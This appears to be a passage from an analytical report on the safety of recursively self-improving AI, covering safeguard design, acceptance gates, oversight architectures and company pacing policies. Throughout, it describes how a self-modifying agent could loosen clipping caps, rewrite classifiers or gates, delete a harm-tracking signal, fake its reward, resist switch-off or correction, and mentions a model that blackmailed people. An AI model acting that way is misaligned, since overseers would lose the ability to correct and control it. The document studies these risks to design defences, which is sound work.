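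People can also remain formally in charge without exercising much control. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, suggests that people who must approve each step might stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Judges already tend to defer to opaque risk scores in bail decisions, and a superhuman AI's arguments about its successor would be much harder to dispute.

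Conitzer's main claim is that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out, but if it took off, Conitzer sees three levels:

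- A much stronger version of today's AI, which still acts mostly through computers.
- AI that acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories, but still reasons in terms people can follow.
- AI that understands the world through concepts people can't grasp.

At the last level, people might not understand the agent's choices well enough to give useful feedback. An off switch might still work, but nobody would know when to use it.

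People might also choose not to stop the process even if they could. Conitzer models this as a game between two companies. A company gains a benefit of 1 by starting recursive self-improvement, but each process started does expected damage $r$ to both companies. If $r$ is 0.75, starting leaves a company 0.25 better off whatever the other does, so both start and each ends up with −0.5. If $r$ is 1.5, starting leaves a company 0.5 worse off in either case, so neither should start.

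The result changes if a second self-improvement process adds no risk to the first, for instance because self-improvement is either disastrous for everyone or safe no matter who does it. With $r$ at 1.5, neither company would start alone. But if one expects the other to start, it will lose 1.5 by holding back and only 0.5 by joining in. Conitzer compares them to neighbours who both light candles in a house that may be extremely flammable, each because the other is doing it anyway. Control can fail in this way whether or not the AI has anything like an emotion.

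### Whether emotion adds danger

Emotion adds danger, the argument goes, because an inner reward doesn't depend on anyone outside the robot. If a robot learns only from its owner's scores, the owner can end its learning by no longer scoring it. Doing so would barely affect an EG-MRSI robot, because outside reward is such a small part of its total. The robot can also earn reward when nobody has given it a task, so it may keep modifying itself even when its owner has no use for further improvement.

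But withholding reward gives only weak control over any agent. A camera that counts unbroken glasses can supply external reward when nobody is present, and a trained robot can keep following its policy after the rewards stop. The owner has more control through electricity, computing power and write access, which an emotion-driven robot needs as much as any other robot does.

Any other objective that can never be fully met would create much the same pressure as an insatiable emotion. Suppose one robot has an artificial emotion that rewards learning progress, and another is rewarded for every glass it washes, both without limit. Each has reasons to get better hardware, improve its learning and avoid being switched off. Giving either robot a target it could reach would weaken the argument.

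An emotional reward may even make runaway improvement less likely, because it can be easier to fake. The glass-counting robot has to fake what a camera records, but an EG-MRSI robot could hold its own appraisal at the maximum. A better learning rule would then bring no additional reward, and in the growth model $C$ could stop rising whatever the value of $p$.

Wireheading does not reliably prevent a loss of control, though. Ring and Orseau's deluded agent still had a reason to protect its code, so the danger depends largely on how capable a robot is when it stops improving. A robot that fakes its appraisal in its first week would just be broken, but one that does so after years of real improvement might be able to prevent its owner from switching it off. Developers would also tend to discard the robots that stalled early and build on the ones that kept improving, leaving them with the agents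 least likely to stop on their own.

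## Oversight of agents that modify themselves

An owner can restrain a self-modifying robot with a test, a limit or an off switch, but only if the robot cannot change the restraint. We can therefore check any safeguard by asking whether the agent it restrains can change it (the *write-access test*).

A safeguard's inputs need protection as well as its code. Suppose the household robot may keep a new grip only if a program on its owner's computer calculates that the grip breaks fewer glasses. The robot can't edit the program, but if it writes the log of broken glasses that the program reads, it still controls the result. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts everything the result depends on inside a *protected verification layer*, including the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that issues the decision and the running record of past tests. The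 agent may change its model, training procedure or task code, but no change may bypass or rewrite the layer, and a restart must not reset the record.

A safeguard also needs protection from accidental changes. Irregular studied a maintenance agent that retrained a model it shared with an application. If a safety judge had run on the same weights, the agent would have changed the judge too.

### Which EG-MRSI safeguards the agent could change

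In Ando's formal definition, the self-modification operator changes only the hidden state, so the agent can't change a safeguard stored anywhere else. The table assumes the broader write access that Ando hopes to give the agent, which extends to its learning algorithm and entire policy structure.

| Safeguard | Could the agent change it? | What would have to be outside its write access |
|---|---|---|
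| Gradient clipping | Yes, and it can influence the cap without editing it | The cap and the way of setting it |
| Regulatory toll vector | Yes, if it keeps its own totals | The totals, and a response when one reaches its threshold |
| Oversight classifier | Yes, if the classifier shares its weights or relies on its records | The classifier, its training data and the log of the agent's actions |
| External utility oracle | Unclear, because Ando calls it external but does not say where it runs | The oracle and the step that discards rejected goals |
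| Ethics module | Yes, because it is part of the agent by design | A separate check that can refuse a rewrite |

An agent can loosen the clipping limit without editing it, because the cap depends on the gradient's length during a warm-up period. The cap came to 3.9 in the earlier example, but it would be 170 if the robot were confident and accurate during warm-up, with gradient lengths of 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160. An engineer could avoid this by choosing a fixed cap. Clipping is still the least important of the five, because it limits the strength of the push to rewrite rather than the harm a rewrite can do.

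The classifier and the oracle matter more because they would assess the agent's conduct and goals by a standard other than its own reward. The ethics module could stay inside the agent as a first check, but any rewrite of the module should have to pass a check performed outside the module. Even with all five safeguards protected, EG-MRSI would need an acceptance gate to test whether a rewrite works.

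### Four kinds of acceptance gate

| Gate | Rule for accepting a rewrite | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of benefit | A proof shows that it raises utility | Every accepted rewrite is optimal by that utility | Proofs are rarely feasible for real programs |
| Statistical test | Fresh trials show an improvement | A limited chance of ever accepting a rewrite that doesn't help | Many trials and some missed improvements |
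| Capacity limit | Results improve by a margin, and the new version is not too flexible | Each accepted rewrite very probably lowers the true error rate | A lot of data and a limit on what the agent can become |
| Human approval | A person agrees to it | Someone has had the chance to refuse | The reviewer's time |

### Proof of benefit

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and a utility function. Its proof searcher looks for a proof that a rewrite would be useful, and the machine carries out the rewrite as soon as the searcher finds one. According to *Gödel Machines*, the proof must also show that rewriting now is better than searching for an alternative, so each accepted rewrite is globally optimal by the machine's utility function.

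The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including this gate. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber extends the guarantee to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. The gate therefore fails the write-access test, although the machine must pass the gate's check before changing the gate. This protection is strong if the axioms and the utility function are right, but a mistake in either could lead the machine to remove the gate permanently.

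A proof also can't correct a bad goal. If a Gödel machine used EG-MRSI's reward as its utility, it might be able to prove fairly easily that the constant appraisal described earlier earns the maximum reward at every step. It would then install that appraisal.

### Statistical tests

Most agents have to rely on trials to judge changes to themselves, and repeated trials let some bad changes through. Suppose a rewrite that makes no difference has a 5% chance of passing an agent's test. If the agent tries 100 such rewrites, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

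A rewrite that does not help the agent handle glasses may still do harm elsewhere. If 10 of the 100 rewrites also weakened a habit that the test doesn't measure, such as stopping when a child comes near, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of those 10 would pass the test.

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of error over the agent's whole lifetime. The owner chooses a total error budget $\delta$, and one way to divide it is to give the $k$-th test an error rate of

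$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With an error budget of 5%, the first test has an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the hundredth 0.0005%. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests are run, so the chance of ever accepting a rewrite that fails to improve the score is at most 5%. This holds even if the agent bases each proposal on earlier results. But each test must be valid on its own, which usually means freezing the new version before collecting fresh trials.

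Stricter tests need more evidence. Suppose a rewrite would save 5 more glasses in every 100. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one simple test. By that formula, about 9,500 paired trials are enough for a 90% chance of accepting the rewrite if it is the first one tested, and about 20,100 are enough if it is the hundredth. Other tests may need fewer trials.

Wu and colleagues measured these drawbacks on a program that could change how finely it divided a calculation. They ran the program 2,000 times, with 40 rounds of proposals in each run.

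| Gate | Runs that accepted a change that didn't help | Tasks solved at the end | Comparisons used per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Full test, 5% error rate each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Full test, 5% lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The full tests prevented the errors, and the lifetime budget only made the agents perform worse. In a set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect, and it made the agents miss useful changes. A small improvement had a 29% chance of passing an ordinary test, but only a 5% chance if it was the tenth change tested under the budget.

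The method also worked in a short run on an image classifier. The first proposed version was 11.9 percentage points more accurate on fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but 25,000 fresh comparisons showed no gain, so the gate rejected it.

The guarantee covers only the score the owner chose. If the score counts only unbroken glasses, a rewrite that saves more glasses but stops the robot from pausing near children will pass. Wu and colleagues also point out that the guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

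A rewrite can also change the conditions under which the agent works. Once the robot handles mugs well, for example, its owner may start giving it crystal. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends the statistical gate to correct for such shifts and to reject a change when the evidence is inconclusive. The paper does not prove that the extended gate is safe when the agent proposes the changes itself.

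Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, an agent with a lifetime budget of this kind will almost surely accept only a finite number of changes. An owner who wants both a lifetime guarantee and continuing improvement would have to keep supplying stronger evidence.

### Limits on capacity

A self-modifying agent can also become too flexible to learn reliably from the evidence it has. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) measures flexibility by *capacity*, the largest number of cases that a learner could sort in every possible way. The earlier smile detector example had eight kinds of face and 256 ways to sort them. A detector that could learn any of the 256 has a capacity of 8, and photos of five kinds of face are not enough to determine how it should sort the other three.

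A robot that rewrites itself can keep adding capacity. Each addition may help the robot fit its latest trials better, until it has in effect memorised its practice glasses and handles new ones no better than before. Wang and colleagues call this conflict between immediate gains and later learning the *utility–learning tension*. They prove that an agent can be guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples, whatever kind of data it meets, if and only if the combined capacity of all the versions it could become has a fixed limit.

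Their *Two-Gate* rule accepts a rewrite only if the new version belongs to a family with capacity of at most $K$, fixed in advance, and

$$\hat R_V(\text{new}) \le \hat R_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau), \qquad \varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat R_V$ is the error rate on $n$ trials kept separate from training, and $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The margin $\varepsilon_V$ allows for chance, and $\delta_V$ is the probability that this margin is too small. With a capacity of 10, a $\delta_V$ of 5% and 10,000 trials, $\varepsilon_V$ is about 3.6 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. The robot's error rate would then have to fall by 7.2 points plus $\tau$, or by 22.8 points plus $\tau$ with only 1,000 trials.

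In return, each accepted rewrite very probably lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. The robot can also reuse the same trials for many rewrites, as long as the owner set the limits before seeing the results. But it can accept only a limited number of rewrites. For example, if the robot drops 30% of glasses, the best permitted version would drop 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, it can accept at most ten.

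The guarantee assumes that the glasses keep coming from the same mix. It also depends on what Wang and colleagues call *gate integrity*, which means that the gate must stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the capacity limit. Otherwise, an agent that benefits from more capacity has a reason to weaken the gate. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully solved this regress. In practice, the chain of protections has to end at something the agent cannot modify.

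### Human approval

A human reviewer can reject a rewrite for reasons that no test covers, but reviewing takes time. If the robot rewrites itself every hour and each review takes 30 minutes, its owner would have to spend 84 hours a week reviewing.

One way to oversee these agents is to review only their most important changes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* proposes SARSI, a design that requires the owner's approval for changes to the agent's founding mission, privacy policy, intended users, maximum autonomy or effects on the outside world. The agent can adopt smaller goals by itself if they stay within its mission, are measurable and reversible, have a limit on time or budget, and need no new permissions. It can reduce its own authority immediately but can't expand it.

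It is hard to know which changes are important. SARSI rates changes to memory as low to moderate risk, yet in one experiment by Shao and colleagues, notes about ordinary programming in an agent's memory cut its refusals by almost half. A reviewer who looked only at changes to code and weights would have missed this.

Oversight also depends on the agent continuing to learn from correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that self-modification can make an agent resistant to later updates, so that human feedback has little effect. For example, if the robot had gained too much capacity, it might treat each correction as an isolated exception. If its owner told it not to leave one glass near the edge of the table, it could still leave the next glass there. An overseer should therefore check periodically that the agent still applies corrections to new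 cases.

### Emotions as safeguards

Acceptance gates operate only when the agent proposes a change to itself, whereas a protective emotion could operate at every step, even when nobody is watching. If near misses had left the robot with something like fear of sudden movements near its gripper, it could slow down as soon as a child reached for a glass, and might do the same for a dog. Something like empathy could make people's distress reduce the robot's reward, which would discourage harms that no rule covers.

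Steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that adjusting an agent's artificial emotions could prevent some harmful behavior but might have side effects. Steering the model toward calm stopped it from blackmailing people but also made it more prone to flattery.

Rathva, Srivastava and Mishra (2025), in *Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings*, propose a formal version of a protective emotion, without experiments. Each agent maintains an internal signal $E$ that tracks the harm it is likely to cause. Before acting, it forecasts the value of $E$ after each possible action and calculates a reference value $E^{\text{ref}}$ that gives the most weight to the least harmful actions. Its reward then becomes

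$$r' = r - \lambda\,\lVert E - E^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2$$

The full penalty also includes the harm signals of neighbouring agents, which works somewhat like empathy.

Suppose $E$ is a single number, and the robot can either reach past a child for a glass, which would raise $E$ to 2, or wait, which would leave it at 0. With the standard weighting, $E^{\text{ref}}$ is about 0.04. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, reaching past the child brings a penalty of 1.93 and a reward of 1 for the glass, so waiting is better. But if the robot rewrote itself so that $E$ and all its forecasts stayed at 0, it would get the full reward of 1 for reaching, with no penalty.

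Whether the robot would have a reason to delete its fear depends on how the fear affects its decisions. If fear only slows the robot's arm, deleting the fear will look like an improvement, because the robot will handle more glasses. If avoiding harm is one of the robot's goals, a realistic agent, in Everitt and colleagues' sense, will keep the fear because it can predict that a fearless version would do more harm. A hedonistic agent like EG-MRSI's would have a reason to delete the fear in either case, since it would no longer count the harm afterwards.

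Rathva and colleagues partly address the problem by having designers define and measure harm independently of the agent's policy, while the agent learns only to predict it. To prevent what they call "collusion" between the policy and the predictor, they have the agent make its forecasts with a slowly changing copy of the predictor. This could help during ordinary training, but an agent that could rewrite its own code could also rewrite the copy.

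Permanently denying the agent write access to the emotion would solve this problem, but the robot could then never unlearn a mistaken fear on its own, such as a fear of anyone wearing red. Someone else would have to update the emotion using reliable records of what caused harm.

### Designs that limit and audit what may change

SARSI treats the learning agent as an untrusted source of proposals and leaves judging them to an external *governance plane*. The plane runs under a separate administrative identity and, for high-risk systems, on a separate host or behind a separate security boundary. It includes permission rules, spending limits, hidden tests, a tamper-evident log, saved earlier versions and a shutdown channel. If a rule is missing or the evaluation is uncertain, the system blocks the action.

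A new version must meet five conditions:

- It performs better on held-out tasks by at least a set amount.
- It reaches a minimum score for safety.
- It does not increase risk by more than a set limit.
- It needs no permissions beyond the approved ones.
- Its records are complete, and the previous version can be restored.

The separate safety score could catch a loss of refusals like the one Shao and colleagues found, but only if someone had thought to test for it.

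In SARSI, external services estimate the agent's competence at each kind of task from verified results, and the agent's stated confidence is only one input. Before proposing a change to itself, the agent must predict the effects. If its predictions are often wrong, the system places less trust in its later proposals and may restrict its search for new ones. An EG-MRSI agent built this way could keep its emotion formula but couldn't raise its confidence score just by rewriting its own estimator. SARSI has not been implemented, so it is unclear how well this would work or how much it would slow the agent down.

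*AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026) describes a system of the same name that is already running but has a narrower purpose, which is to simulate characters whose lives continue between conversations with users. The part that changes is the character's *State*, which includes current concerns, relationships and stage of life. A generated event can change the State only after it has become an observation and then passed a review of the evidence.

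This separation is meant to stop a character from mistaking its own repetitions for new evidence. Suppose the household robot writes in its notes that it is bad at handling glasses, then reads the note and writes it again each day. After a week it has seven notes but only one observation. A self-modifying agent that counted each note as separate evidence could become very sure of something it had barely tested.

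Li audited how repetitive the simulated lives became. Eight language models, running without the full system, generated 1,600 events over 40 simulated days. Each event could seem plausible, but 79% to 88% repeated earlier themes. In a separate comparison, the production version of AutoPersonas reduced repetition from 61.8% to 39.4%. Li published the measures but kept the mechanisms behind the improvement secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can check the outcome but not the method. The audits show that outside measurement can reveal a gradual problem that isn't visible in any single event. They did not test whether reviewing the evidence makes self-modification safer.

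### Rules for companies

The write-access test also applies to companies that use AI to improve AI, because a company can change any limit it sets for itself. Anthropic, for example, decides where to set its early-warning threshold for automated AI research and what to do when a model crosses it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive also calls for legal limits, proposing legislation based on five principles (Amodei, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement, so that it never becomes fully recursive, and control the overall pace of frontier AI. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry.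 A law would put the limits outside each company's direct control, though companies could still lobby to change it.

Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could become longer. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model, by at least six weeks according to Amodei.

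Critics consider these steps far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate because, if runaway self-improvement took six more generations of Claude, the waits would add only 84 days. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

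Any rule would also have to define recursive self-improvement. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. A rule based on the broader definition would cover work that laboratories have done for years, but one based on the narrower definition might not apply until people had lost most of their influence over the process.

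OpenAI has said that whether and how to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on "informed democratic choices". This condition is weaker than requiring a person to approve each round of self-improvement. The company also aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These measures concern what a model can do, who examines it and how quickly a company may use it, but none limits an agent's internal motivation. A model with an insatiable reward for confidence would face the same 14-day wait as one with a drive that could be satisfied. An embedded evaluator could examine this difference, but none of Amodei's five principles specifically calls for it.

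SARSI comes closer to regulating motivation. It bars the agent from treating its own continued operation, replication or influence as goals in themselves, and allows it to do only approved work when idle, such as organising its memory or retesting past failures. Regulators could require something similar, but they would need a way to check compliance. An inspector could read the reward formula in EG-MRSI, but a language model whose emotion-like states came from training has no such formula, and researchers still disagree about whether the directions they have found represent emotions or situations.
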